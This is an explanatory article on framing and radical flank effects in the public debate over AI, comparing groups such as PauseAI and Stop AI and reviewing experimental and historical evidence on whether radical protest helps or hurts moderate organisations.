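# Strategic messaging and radical flanks in AI acceleration and AI safety advocacy

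## What are strategic messaging and radical flanks?

In the study of social movements, strategic messaging means choosing how to present an issue for its effect on an audience, without changing the aims behind the message. A radical flank is a group within a movement whose tactics or demands are visibly more extreme than the mainstream's. Both ideas apply to the public argument over artificial intelligence, in which some organisations want to slow or stop work on the most powerful systems and others want to speed it up.

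PauseAI belongs to the first camp. The Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded it in Utrecht in May 2023, and it campaigns for a worldwide halt to developing the most advanced AI. Its protesters must promise to obey the law under a code of conduct in which PauseAI calls violence "the quickest way to undermine our message". Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner met through the group. According to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026), they bonded over civil resistance and direct action, which PauseAI does not allow, and in 2024 they founded Stop AI. They did not leave entirely by choice, as Holly Elmore, who runs the separate organisation PauseAI US, told Sharon Goldman for *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) that she had "kicked them out".

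Stop AI went on to block the doors of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, the group's case for the blockade, rests partly on the necessity defence, a legal argument that excuses a crime committed in an emergency to prevent a greater harm. It also presents the blockade as a signal to worried members of the public that they can act too. Both groups thought advanced AI could be catastrophic, but they fell out over what protesters may do about it.

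### Frames and how groups adjust them

A frame is the way a message presents an issue, including what the problem is, who is to blame and what to do about it. Sociologists took the idea from Erving Goffman, who used the word for the mental schemes by which people make sense of events. In *Framing Processes and Social Movements*, a review of the field, Benford and Snow (2000) give a movement's frame three tasks. Diagnostic framing identifies the problem and assigns blame, prognostic framing sets out a solution and a plan for achieving it, and motivational framing gives people a reason to act rather than merely agree. PauseAI does all three in its public material, arguing that companies are building systems nobody knows how to make safe, that governments should halt the work, and that volunteers can get things done without much money.

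These tasks can conflict. Benford found that activists in the American nuclear disarmament movement who stressed how severe and urgent the threat was came to feel less able to do anything about it, and that they dealt with this by talking about duty. A movement that warns of existential risk (the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control) presumably faces the same difficulty. PauseAI's protest code has a rule headed "Action over doom" that seems meant to address it.

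Benford and Snow distinguish frames from ideology, the broader and more durable set of beliefs that frames draw on. A single group's equivalent of an ideology is its core commitment, the aim or belief it would keep even if its public message changed. Framing is strategic when people use it deliberately to achieve a goal, such as winning recruits, money or votes.

A message can be strategic and still honest. A commenter on *You aren't in charge of the Overton window*, an essay about AI messaging, gives the example of calling AI systems "grown not crafted". The phrase is strategic because a lay audience will grasp it faster than a technical account of training, and the commenter thinks it is just as truthful. Contested slogans are harder to judge, because whether they sound sincere or manipulative depends on whether the listener shares the speaker's politics.

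Snow, Rochford and colleagues (1986), in *Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation*, studied how organisations bring their frames into line with those of the people they hope to win over. There are four ways of doing it:

- Bridging links two frames that fit together but had no connection. PauseAI did this when it joined Pull the Plug, Assemble and other groups with different worries about AI for a single coalition march.
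- Amplification plays up a value the audience already holds. An AI company that presents its own growth as a matter of national strength is amplifying patriotism.
- Extension widens the message to concerns that matter to the audience but were not originally the group's own, as when an organisation that began with extinction risk takes up child safety or jobs.
- Transformation replaces an old understanding with a new one. Effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement that began in 2022 and wants AI and other technology to advance as fast as possible, attempts this when it recasts caution as the real danger because delay postpones cures and growth.

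Benford and Snow cite studies in which extension set off quarrels inside movements over ideological purity and turf. They also distinguish internal disputes about what is true or what the remedy should be from disputes between members who agree on those points but disagree about how to present them. Outsiders can easily confuse the two.

### Telling a new message from a new aim

A new slogan may reflect a change in a group's views or only in how it presents them. The laws the group asks for, what it spends money on, and what it tells its own supporters can help show which has changed. Research on framing gives some support for these checks. Benford and Snow argue that a frame's credibility depends partly on whether an organisation's claims match its actions, and they report that activists adjust frames depending on whether they are speaking in public or among themselves.

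The laws a group backs are one sign of its aim. If a group that used to warn of extinction now talks about children and chatbots, while backing a bill that would still cap the size of the largest AI models, it has changed its message but probably not its aim. A modest bill is weaker evidence, because a group with a very large aim may ask for very little this year. In *tlevin's Shortform*, a post on AI safety policy, tlevin observes that the more effective people in Washington look for small wins that move policy closer to their ideal.

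Spending is harder to adjust for show. A political committee can run advertisements about taxes or crime, but if it picks its candidates by their votes on AI bills, it is spending to influence AI policy. Spending is often hard to check, though, because many organisations publish their accounts late or in little detail.

The third check compares public speech with internal speech. *You aren't in charge of the Overton window* describes how effective altruists (members of a philanthropic movement that funds much AI safety work) spoke publicly of "global catastrophes" when they meant existential risk, and its author admits doing the same. Anyone who read the movement's internal discussions could have noticed the difference. But internal speech doesn't always show what people believe either, because leaders have reasons to rouse or reassure members.

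PauseAI publishes its internal messaging rule on its values page, under the heading "Diversity in risks, uniformity in desires". Members may worry about extinction, cybersecurity or democracy, and may give different reasons to different audiences, so long as they all ask for a pause. On the same page, PauseAI promises not to sugarcoat the message and tells members to take extra care not to look crazy. These instructions are consistent if the first covers what members say and the second covers how they say it.

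If a group's slogans change but all three checks stay the same, the group has changed its messaging. If all three change together, it has most likely changed its aim. If the results are mixed, the question should stay open, as it often will with young organisations.

### Radical flanks and their effects

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, define a radical flank as "a discrete activist group within a larger movement" whose agenda or tactics are perceptibly more radical than those of other groups in the movement. A group's agenda is what it wants to achieve, and its tactics are what it does to get there, such as marching, suing or blocking a door. Simpson and colleagues varied the two separately in their experiments and found that tactics accounted for most of the effect on support for moderate factions. Dasch,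 Bellm and colleagues (2024), in *The Radical Flank*, follow earlier scholars in adding that a group can also be radical in its beliefs, choice of words and unwillingness to compromise. In AI safety, a commenter on *Epistemic advantages of working as a moderate* independently draws a similar distinction between holding moderate beliefs and adopting moderate strategies, and points out that a person can do one without the other.

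Whether a tactic or demand counts as radical depends on the audience. In *Radical Flank Effects*, the sociologist Herbert Haines ties the word to how much legitimacy outside audiences grant a group's objectives, rhetoric and tactics. Kirchner made this argument for his own side in a press release quoted in WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*. He said PauseAI might look radical "amongst AI people and techies", but that neither it nor a complete stop to the technology was radical to the general public.

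A radical flank effect is the effect of radicals' actions on moderates. A positive effect is a gain in support, money or influence for moderates, and a negative effect is a loss. Morgan (1990), in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, a review of Haines's book on the civil rights movement, reports that Haines counted both helpful and harmful consequences and looked for them in organisations' outside funding. Radicals may at the same time lose support for themselves, or even for the cause, so a positive flank effect doesn't necessarily mean success for the movement.

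Two psychological processes have opposite effects. Suppose a legislator reads that protesters have chained themselves to OpenAI's doors, and the next day she gets a meeting request from PauseAI. She may find PauseAI mild by comparison (a contrast effect), or she may group both together as "AI protesters" and decline (an assimilation effect, or guilt by association).

Other people try to influence which of these she experiences. Simpson and colleagues note that moderates may publicly disown the radicals and that opponents may try to tie the two together. PauseAI US has worked hard to disown Stop AI. Its statement, posted online alongside WIRED's story, says it has not worked with Stop AI since that group was founded, turns away signs with imagery such as blood, and assigns a volunteer to keep the pavement clear. Labels matter too. When Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting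 over AI* came out, PauseAI supporters complained in the comments that it portrayed them as "anti-AI", and the newsletter added a clarification.

### The Overton window is something else

AI safety writers often conflate the flank effect with the Overton window. The Mackinac Center, a free-market institute in Michigan, defines the window in *What is the Overton Window* (2025) as the range of policies that politicians can support without risking a backlash from voters. Joseph Overton developed the idea there in the mid-1990s to explain to donors how a think tank influences policy. *Radical Flank Effect and Reasonable Moderate Effect*, an essay about AI politics, describes the flank effect as radicals shifting this window.

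But the window concerns policies and the flank effect concerns groups, so a shift in the window and a flank effect can each occur without the other. If a blockade prompts donors to give to PauseAI but makes no legislator more willing to vote for a pause, the flank effect is positive and the window hasn't moved. The window can also move without a flank. The Mackinac Center's own example is US drink-driving law, which tightened after decades of lobbying by Mothers Against Drunk Driving. *You aren't in charge of the Overton window* argues that a sudden advance in the technology, rather than anyone's messaging plan, brought AI risk into public debate.

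The same essay discusses an attempt to shift the Overton window that ended in assimilation. Activists who adopted the slogan "Defund the Police" in 2020 expected a maximal demand to make milder police reforms look centrist. Opponents then attributed the slogan to moderate Democrats, most of whom had never held the position. tlevin worries that radical AI policy proposals can likewise make their proponents' allies look unreasonable, but concedes that there is little systematic evidence on either side. Both arguments rest on experience and anecdote, and the "Defund" story is easier to tell in hindsight than it would have been to predict, which the essay says is true of such stories in general.

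### Does a lone attacker count?

On 10 April 2026 someone attacked the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with an incendiary weapon, and police arrested a 20-year-old man. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says the suspect had joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. Stop AI says he once asked on its public forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, was firmly told yes, and stopped posting. Both groups told Goldman he was never a member.

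Such a person is not a radical flank by Simpson and colleagues' definition, because he is not a group and no part of the movement organised him. Moderates can still suffer assimilation, which depends on the associations an audience makes. Elmore, who was in Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, kept switching between that work and questions about the attack, and she complained that the supposed connection smeared her. It seems best to treat lone violence as a separate cause that can have a similar effect, also because a movement can bargain with a radical group or expel it, but can do neither with someone who never joined.

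### Who stands where

The inside game means seeking change from within companies and governments, and the outside game means putting public pressure on them. Groups that play the inside game are not always moderate. Transformer describes ControlAI as the most professionalised of the activist groups, one that holds no demonstrations and has persuaded British MPs and Lords to sign a statement on AI's extinction risk. Yet ControlAI wants a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and in 2023 it flew a blimp over an international AI summit. Some groups play both games. *One year of PauseAI UK* reports a London march of around 300 people in February 2026 and a weekend event after which several attendees met their members of the European Parliament.

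The table runs from moderate to radical on each side.

| Actor | What it wants | How it pursues it |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety** | | |
| Policy institutes | Testing, disclosure and similar duties for AI companies | Research and briefings for officials |
| ControlAI | A ban on superintelligence | Lobbying and advertising |
| PauseAI | A global halt until development is safe and under democratic control | Legal protest and volunteer lobbying |
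| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | An international agreement to halt work towards superintelligence | Books, research and briefings |
| Stop AI | A permanent global ban on superintelligence | Blockades and other civil disobedience |
| **Acceleration** | | |
| Companies and trade groups | Light national rules in place of separate state laws | Lobbying |
| Leading the Future, political committees with backing from AI investors and executives | Much the same | Election spending for and against candidates |
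| e/acc | The fastest possible technological progress | Online posts, memes and manifestos |
| Those who would welcome AI replacing humans | Acceptance of AI as humanity's successor | Talks and essays |

Any single ordering is rough because it combines demands, language and tactics. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, comes after PauseAI because its language is stronger. Yudkowsky's book with Nate Soares, the institute's president, is titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Ranked by tactics alone, the institute would be beside the think tanks. PauseAI's demand is radical, since halting the frontier of a major industry worldwide is about as large a request as a campaign can make, but its tactics are moderate, to the point of keeping the pavement clear. A group that blockaded an office to win a disclosure rule would combine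 a moderate demand with radical tactics.

On the acceleration side, radicalism is almost entirely a matter of beliefs and language. No accelerationist group appears to have taken up lawbreaking protest, and such a group seems to have little reason to, since the industry already has so much access. Simpson and colleagues found that tactics drive flank effects more than agendas do. If this holds here, e/acc and the advocates of replacement should do less than Stop AI to make their own moderates look mild.

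## Do radical groups make moderate ones more popular?

The finding that tactics matter more than agendas comes from two online experiments in which Simpson and colleagues surveyed 2,772 Americans. These experiments are also the most cited evidence that radicals help moderates. They showed a small gain for moderates, which researchers have since found in some settings but not in others.

### Two experiments, on animals and on climate

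Everyone in these experiments read about two campaign groups in the same movement and rated each of them. Simpson and colleagues made the first group's agenda and tactics either moderate or radical. The second group was moderate and was described identically to everyone, so any difference in its ratings must come from the first group or from chance.

In the animal rights experiment, which had 1,116 participants, the group that varied wanted either better conditions on factory farms or a complete end to the eating and use of animals. Its moderate tactics were marches and teach-ins, and its radical ones were blocking traffic, dousing streets and meat lorries with blood and entrails, and sometimes advocating violence against farmers. The group that stayed the same, People Against Cruelty to Animals, held demonstrations with singing and speeches. The climate experiment had 1,656 participants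 and a plan registered in advance. The group that varied wanted either to phase fossil fuels out of cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all use of them within one year. Its members either marched or damaged company property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

When the neighbour used radical tactics, support for the moderate group was 5.25 on a seven-point scale in the animal rights experiment, against 5.01 when the neighbour was peaceful. In the climate experiment the figures were 73.15 and 69.31 on a 100-point scale. Dividing each gain by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers spread, makes the two comparable:

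- Animal rights: (5.25 − 5.01) ÷ 1.70 ≈ 0.14
- Climate: (73.15 − 69.31) ÷ 27.8 ≈ 0.14

If we compared one random person from each condition, the person who had read about radical tactics would be more supportive of the moderate group about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if reading about them had no effect.

In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics reduced support for the radical group itself from 3.94 to 2.99, a drop about four times the size of the moderate group's gain. A radical agenda reduced it more, from 4.46 to 2.53. On these figures, a movement that values both groups equally would lose more support than it gained, though one that mainly needs a respectable group to send to legislators might still think the trade-off worthwhile.

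The size of the gain also varied with the neighbour's agenda:

| Neighbour's agenda | Support for moderates, neighbour peaceful | Support for moderates, neighbour uses radical tactics | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal rights: moderate | 4.90 | 5.32 | 0.42 |
| Animal rights: radical | 5.12 | 5.17 | 0.05 |
| Climate: moderate | 68.44 | 73.52 | 5.08 |
| Climate: radical | 70.19 | 72.80 | 2.61 |

In the animal rights experiment, the gain almost vanished when the radical group had a radical agenda as well as radical tactics. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance, with a P-value of 0.064 against the usual threshold of 0.05. The P-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if agenda made no difference. In the climate experiment, the gain was again smaller with a radical agenda, but the difference was far from significant (P = 0.366). The pattern may therefore be noise.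 If it isn't, that would matter a good deal, because actual radical groups, including Stop AI, tend to have both radical tactics and radical agendas, and the animal rights experiment found almost no gain from that combination.

Simpson and colleagues explain the gain as a contrast effect. Next to a radical group, the moderates' tactics seemed less radical (their score fell from 19.1 to 14.9 on the climate experiment's scale), people identified with the moderates more, and those who identified with them supported them. The researchers measured these steps but did not manipulate them, so the order is partly inferred. The climate experiment also gave slight evidence of guilt by association, because the remaining effect of radical tactics was negative after controlling for how popular people thought the moderates were with others. Democrats, Republicans and independents reacted similarly.

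The experimenters warn that their procedure makes a contrast effect more likely, because participants encountered the radicals and the moderates within minutes of each other. Someone who hears about a blockade in March and a peaceful group in June may remember only that "climate protesters" are a nuisance. The experiments also compared moderates presented alongside radicals with moderates presented alongside other moderates, so they don't show how moderates would do on their own.

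### Attempts to find the effect again

Dasch and colleagues ran a similar pair of experiments before the American results came out. In the British one, 485 participants read about PlanetVeg, a group that protested peacefully against a university's decision to offer less sustainable food at its events. Some read that a second group, SuperGreens, was equally peaceful, while others read that it harassed passers-by who ignored its petition and held a demonstration that injured a security guard. Support for PlanetVeg averaged 3.36 out of 7 among participants who read about the peaceful SuperGreens and 4.12 among those who read about the violent version. The difference is half a standard deviation, more than three times what Simpson and colleagues found.

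The American experiment, with 455 participants, described a local campaign against fracking in which the radicals rioted and vandalised the mayor's house. Support for the moderates was 3.83 when they appeared alongside these radicals and 3.56 when they appeared alongside a peaceful group, a gain of 0.16 standard deviations that was not significant (P = 0.156). This is only weak evidence against an effect, because the estimate is almost the same as Simpson and colleagues', and with about 150 people in each condition the experiment had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect that small. Dasch and colleagues also report that the gain appeared after they adjusted for how people rated the radicals. This is weak support for an effect, because the violence itself lowered those ratings, and adjusting for something the treatment has changed can produce a gain by itself.

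The moderates' gain was statistically significant among Americans who already sympathised with environmentalism, but there was no gain among those who did not. Nearly all the British participants were sympathetic, with only 6.8% scoring at or below the midpoint of the scale. Radicals may therefore help moderates mainly among people who already partly agree with them. However, the difference between the two American groups was not statistically significant (P = 0.107).

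One result of the British experiment counts against the contrast explanation. When SuperGreens was violent, people supported PlanetVeg more, even though they rated PlanetVeg as slightly more extreme (2.32 against 2.08). The extra support therefore didn't come from PlanetVeg looking milder.

Kane (2025), in *Replication of The Radical Flank*, repeated the British experiment with 127 Americans and found no significant effect, with a difference of 0.03 standard deviations (P = 0.86). The violent version made people see SuperGreens as more radical, but it did not increase support for PlanetVeg or identification with it. Kane notes that the sample was small, that it was less female and less conservative than the original, and that many participants ticked only one of the two correct answers on the comprehension questions. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference is −0.3 to 0.4. This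 is evidence against a gain as large as the British 0.50, at least among Americans, but almost no evidence for or against a gain of 0.14. In October 2025, two months before posting the result, Kane had drafted a plan to repeat the American experiment instead, and calculated that reliably detecting an effect of 0.16 would take 615 people in each condition, more than the budget was likely to allow.

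*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a preprint, reports a much larger, preregistered survey experiment with 8,001 people, representative of French citizens. Participants either read about a peaceful march, an office occupation, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure, or were in a control group. There was no sign that any of the extreme actions increased support for a more moderate climate group. If the five conditions were of equal size, each had about 1,600 people, and a gain of 0.14 standard deviations would have been hard to miss. This is the most serious evidence against a dependable positive flank effect. A small gain may exist for some audiences and some pairs of groups, but this result is a reason not to count on one.

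### Distance between the groups

*They're going too far* reports a preregistered experiment in Austria with 1,407 participants, none of them activists, who were representative of the country by age, gender and region. Moderates gained from a radical flank only when they actively distanced themselves from the radicals' actions, and not when they endorsed them. As in the American experiments, people saw the distancing moderates as less radical and identified with them more. The result helps explain some of the disagreement among other studies, since readers who aren't told where the moderates stand have to guess.

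Shared history may work in the same way. In Dasch and colleagues' American experiment, the newspaper article said that the two groups had split over tactics, as Stop AI's founders did from PauseAI. The British article mentioned no common past, and the moderates gained much more in that experiment. The experimenters suggest this as one possible reason for the difference, though the two studies also differed in country, issue and type of violence.

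A single news story may change very little about how people feel towards groups they already know. *Worth the Risk?* (Joly, Wagner and Carstens, 2025) gave 1,698 people in Germany one of three reports about a climate protest near the transport ministry in Berlin. The protesters stood in a park in the first report, blocked the road in the second, and blocked the road and were attacked by an angry driver in the third. Support for the action on an 11-point scale was 8.0 for the park protest, 5.9 for the blockade, and 5.6 for the blockade with the attack. But the reports did not measurably change feelings towards either Fridays for Future, the school-strike movement that is the moderate wing of German climate protest, or Last Generation, the group best known for gluing its members to roads.

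Joly and colleagues recruited through social media and an old mailing list, so their participants leaned left, and two-thirds were men. They also suspect their text was too weak to displace images formed by years of news coverage. Their data support this, as 23% of the people who read about the peaceful protest in the park later said the activists had blocked the street.

Chamberlain and Madsen published a systematic review of the literature on flank effects in 2025. According to the University of Hamburg's *Study of the month*, it found that many studies report positive effects, few report no effect, and "a negative radical flank effect seems more likely" when violence is involved. The scarcity of null results is somewhat suspect, since studies that find nothing are harder to publish, and the French and German experiments both found no effect on the moderates. The warning about violence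 is plausible, but the experiments don't clearly support it. Simpson and colleagues' radicals threw stones and SuperGreens injured a guard, and the moderates gained in both cases. However, participants spent only a few minutes reading about invented groups, and real violence would bring arrests, funerals and hostile politicians.

### Just Stop Oil on the M25

In November 2022 the British climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for a working week by climbing onto the gantries above it. Researchers knew the dates beforehand, which gave them a rare chance to survey the same people before and after. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Social Change Lab, which ran the survey through the polling firm YouGov, had already described the survey in detail.

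The first survey round reached 1,741 people, and 1,415 of them answered again after the protests. Support for Friends of the Earth, a large and conventional environmental charity, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. That rise alone is weak evidence that the protests increased support, because COP27, the United Nations climate conference, filled the news with climate stories in the same fortnight. The researchers therefore looked at changes in individuals and found that people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil increased most also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth (P = 0.007) and to identify with it more (P = 0.004).

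The link between awareness of Just Stop Oil and support for Friends of the Earth is statistically clear but very weak. Each extra point of awareness went with 0.09 points more support, and awareness rose by 0.21 points on average. Multiplying the two gives a gain in support of about 0.02 points, roughly a third of the 0.06-point rise over the fortnight. Awareness had little room to grow, since 87% of respondents said before the blockade that they had heard of Just Stop Oil.

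A more basic objection is that awareness was self-reported, and nobody was randomly assigned to hear about the blockade. A person who followed the news closely that week might have learned more about Just Stop Oil and also warmed to environmental charities, without one causing the other. As Social Change Lab acknowledges, the first questionnaire may also have reminded people of both groups and sharpened the contrast by presenting them together. Its reply to the COP27 problem is that greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with support for Friends of the Earth but not with support for climate policy, whereas more climate news in general should have increased both. This is a reasonable reply, but it does less to rule out the possibility that some people simply became more interested in campaign groups.

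Awareness of Just Stop Oil may have polarised views on climate policy. People who were more aware of the group were less supportive of climate policies if they felt little connection to Friends of the Earth, and more supportive if they felt close to it. This pattern was strong in a comparison of overall levels (P < 0.001), but that might only mean that partisans on both sides pay more attention to protesters. When Social Change Lab tested changes over the fortnight, which is closer to a test of cause and effect, the pattern was too weak to be significant (P = 0.14).

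### The activist's dilemma

Extreme protest can make a movement better known but less popular, while peaceful protest may go unnoticed. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) tested the effect on popularity in six experiments on movements that included animal rights, opposition to Donald Trump and opposition to abortion. Participants who read about actions such as blocking a highway or vandalising property supported the movement less than those who read about milder protests. An earlier version of the work, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*, attributes the loss of support to weaker identification with the movement and acknowledges that extreme tactics are good at winning publicity.

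In five of the six experiments, people also became less supportive of the movement's central cause. If this is typical, radical groups could make moderate groups more popular while making the cause they share less popular. The evidence is mixed. The French experiment supports Feinberg and colleagues' finding. Extreme protests reduced people's willingness to join the climate movement and their support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, and more extreme actions caused larger drops. But Simpson and colleagues, two of whom also wrote *The activist's dilemma*, found no harm to support for climate policy or to people's willingness to eat less meat. In Joly and colleagues' study, blockades did not change support for the protesters' demands. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two further studies by Nylund and colleagues,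 with 178 Australian students and 511 British adults, in which descriptions of blockades and spray paint put people off the activists but not the wider movement or its cause.

Surveys around real unrest have also produced conflicting results. Among those that Dasch and colleagues review, one found that an unexpected riot in Barcelona reduced support for the anti-austerity protest movement. Another, on the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests, found that conservatives were more supportive of the protesters' main policy goals where both peaceful and violent protests had taken place nearby.

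Part of the explanation may be how settled people's opinions are. Most Germans and Britons had made up their minds about climate change long before the experiments, so one more story about a blockade gave them little reason to reconsider. A cause that people have barely thought about could be easier to damage or to promote. But the French result also concerned climate policy, so familiarity can't be the whole explanation. For now, it seems reasonable to expect disruptive tactics to hurt the group that uses them, as nearly every experiment shows, and to treat harm to the cause as a real risk of unknown size.

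### Hostile coverage and the passage of time

Experimenters generally describe radicals in neutral language. In *Do Words Matter*, Testori (2026) points out that newspapers often don't, and so argues for experiments that vary the tone of the coverage as well as the tactics.

Press coverage of radical groups can be far from neutral, as shown by the most thorough study of Just Stop Oil, *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026). Over three years, British newspapers mentioned the group far more often than Greenpeace or Friends of the Earth. In April 2023 its small disruptions overshadowed a London march by Extinction Rebellion that was at least a hundred times larger than any Just Stop Oil protest. But the database the researchers used most often filed the articles under civil unrest and crime, and the *Daily Mail* used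 the word "eco-zealots" in about a third of its articles on the group. There was some benefit in sports coverage, where 427 articles mentioned climate change in July 2023, when activists disrupted Wimbledon and other events, compared with a monthly average of 157.

Berglund and colleagues ask whether the campaign backfired by turning the public against its demand or against the climate movement, by damaging the policy, or by bringing more repression of protest. They conclude that it turned neither the public nor policymakers against Britain's plan for net zero emissions, and that it pushed new oil and gas licences up the political agenda. It had a limited effect on awareness of climate change, partly because awareness was already high. They call the results on support for the movement and on repression ambiguous. They judge that surveys around real events support the idea of flank effects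 only "to a very small extent", which is consistent with the figures from the M25 survey.

Almost all the experiments measure opinion minutes after people read a text. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) instead followed eight German news outlets for years. It used a language model, checked against human readers, to rate the attitude to Fridays for Future in 2,376 articles and 225,121 reader comments. Because that attitude could have changed for other reasons after Last Generation appeared, the study counted a flank effect only where coverage of Last Generation predicted a different attitude from the one that coverage of Fridays for Future itself predicted.

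When Last Generation had been in the news a lot in the previous 30 days, articles were more favourable to Fridays for Future than this baseline, and so were comments on left-leaning sites. Comments on right-leaning sites were less favourable. So contrast was at work among readers on the left, and guilt by association among those on the right, in the same country and the same month. This conflicts with Simpson and colleagues' finding that party made no difference, perhaps because people who comment on news sites are more partisan than paid survey respondents.

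Over longer periods the gains disappeared. The total volume of Last Generation coverage had no differential effect on articles or right-leaning comments, and its effect on left-leaning comments was negative. This fits Simpson and colleagues' warning about timing, since the contrast is strongest when readers have recently encountered both groups. Comments are a poor substitute for a sample of the public, but Mayrhofer and colleagues have the best evidence so far on duration, and it suggests that a moderate group has weeks rather than years to use any advantage it gains from a radical one.

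### Policy, money and the long run

Moderate groups want popularity mostly because it helps them win laws and funding, and these studies barely measure either. Their participants are members of the public, but legislators, officials and donors decide whether a moderate group gets a meeting, and they know the groups better and have more to lose by association. When Just Stop Oil announced in March 2025 that it would end its disruptive protests, it said it had won its demand for no new North Sea licences. Berglund and colleagues can show that the issue became more prominent, but no opinion survey can establish whether the protests led to the licensing policy.

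There is even less good evidence about funding. Dasch and colleagues asked people whether they would donate, and Simpson and colleagues asked whether they would sign a petition or attend an event, but people can say yes without doing any of these things. Organisations' financial accounts are better evidence, and Haines's work on civil rights funding remains the main attempt to use them.

A two-week survey cannot measure slow consequences. Dasch and colleagues cite research by Tompkins in which radical flanks were associated with both political progress and more state repression, which fell on moderates as well as radicals. A new protest law takes years to pass and can restrict a peaceful group long after the public has forgotten the blockade that prompted it.

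## How did radical wings affect moderates in past movements?

Radicals can affect a moderate group through bargaining, donations, attention and repression, even if the public's opinion of the group doesn't change. An official who wants the radicals' disruption to stop may agree to meet the moderates, and donors who dislike the radicals may give the moderates money. Disruption can also put a neglected issue on the front pages, which benefits everyone who works on it, or provoke a law that restricts everyone's protests. The evidence on these four channels comes from account books, election returns and case histories, and is messier than the evidence from experiments.

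### Bargaining

In a hypothetical example, moderates ask an official for a new rule. Granting it would do him 5 units of harm, through complaints from industry and trouble with colleagues, while refusing would do him 3, through bad press. He refuses because that harms him less.

| Situation | Cost of conceding | Cost of refusing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderates act alone | 5 | 3 | Refuses |
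| Radicals add disruption | 5 | 7 | Concedes |
| Conceding now looks like rewarding violence | 8 | 7 | Refuses |

In the second row, the radicals help the moderates, even if nobody likes either group. In the third row, the radicals are just as disruptive, but they make conceding worse for the official by 3 as well as making refusing worse by 4. That is a net push of 1 toward conceding, and the official needed more than 2.

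The second row also holds only if a concession would end the disruption. If the radicals would carry on anyway, the official loses the extra 4 either way. He then loses 9 by conceding and 7 by refusing, so he refuses. Moderates who have no influence over the radicals may therefore have less to offer than they think. A concession could even leave the official worse off, if the milder radicals accept it and withdraw and the most extreme take over.

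When Rainforest Action Network threatened the office-supply chain Staples with protests over recycled paper, Staples turned to the Environmental Defense Fund, a more moderate group, for help.

Officials can bargain only if the law leaves them a choice. *The Radical Flank Revisited* analyses opposition to American hydroelectric plants from 1987 to 2019. Where regulators had wide discretion, the radical flank effect was stronger and the businesses did worse, but where they had little, the effect reversed and the businesses did better. This is some of the best evidence on bargaining because it concerns business outcomes rather than opinions, though dam licensing differs greatly from most protest politics.

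The political scientist Devashree Gupta adds what happens to the radicals themselves, which gives four possible outcomes:

| | Moderates gain | Moderates lose |
|---|---|---|
| Radicals gain | The whole movement grows stronger | The movement radicalises and drives moderates away |
| Radicals lose | Moderates win mild concessions | The whole movement grows weaker |

Gupta uses the term "positive radical flank effect" only when moderates gain and radicals lose. In her model, moderates first decide whether to separate themselves clearly from the radicals, and the authorities then decide whether to concede. A concession goes to the moderates alone if they have separated, and to the whole movement if they haven't. If the authorities refuse and are strong, they repress everyone. If they are weak, a united movement wins as a whole, but in a divided one the radicals gain at the moderates' expense.

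On these outcomes alone, moderates would never do better by distancing themselves from radicals. Whether or not they do so, they gain from a concession and lose to a strong and stubborn government. Against a weak and stubborn government, distancing leaves them worse off. It makes sense only if it makes a concession more likely. In the invented example, it would do so by keeping the government's loss from conceding at 5 instead of letting it rise to 8.

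### Civil rights: the money

Haines collected data on the outside income of seven American civil rights organisations from 1952 to 1970, counting money from individuals, churches, unions, foundations, companies and government. Morgan lists them from moderate to radical: the National Urban League, the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), the Legal Defense and Educational Fund, the Southern Regional Council, Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference, the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE) and the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC).

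When radical action peaked in the early 1960s, financial support for the US civil rights movement grew to roughly five to seven times its earlier level, according to Waging Nonviolence's *Radical tactics are likely to help the climate movement, not hurt it*. Most of the money came from elite white groups, and moderate organisations received more of it than radical ones. After 1965, the income of SNCC and CORE generally fell. Haines concluded that the radicals had increased funding for moderates, contrary to the popular view that Black militancy had provoked a white backlash against the whole movement.

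The moderates' growth is probably real, but it has several other possible explanations. The most obvious problem is that Haines had to estimate 46% of the income figures or leave them blank. King's organisation and CORE would not disclose their full accounts, while moderate groups such as the NAACP had good records. The comparison between moderates and radicals is therefore less reliable than the evidence that the moderates' income rose.

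Donors may also have been responding to events in the South rather than to the radicals. In 1963, television viewers saw police in Birmingham, Alabama, turn dogs and fire hoses on peaceful marchers, and might have given to any civil rights group afterwards. This would explain the rise in total income, though not why moderates got more of it.

After 1965, some donors may have moved their money from SNCC to the NAACP as SNCC took up Black Power, came out against the Vietnam War and expelled its white members. This would still be a flank effect, but the moderates would be gaining money the radicals had lost, so the movement as a whole would have no more than before.

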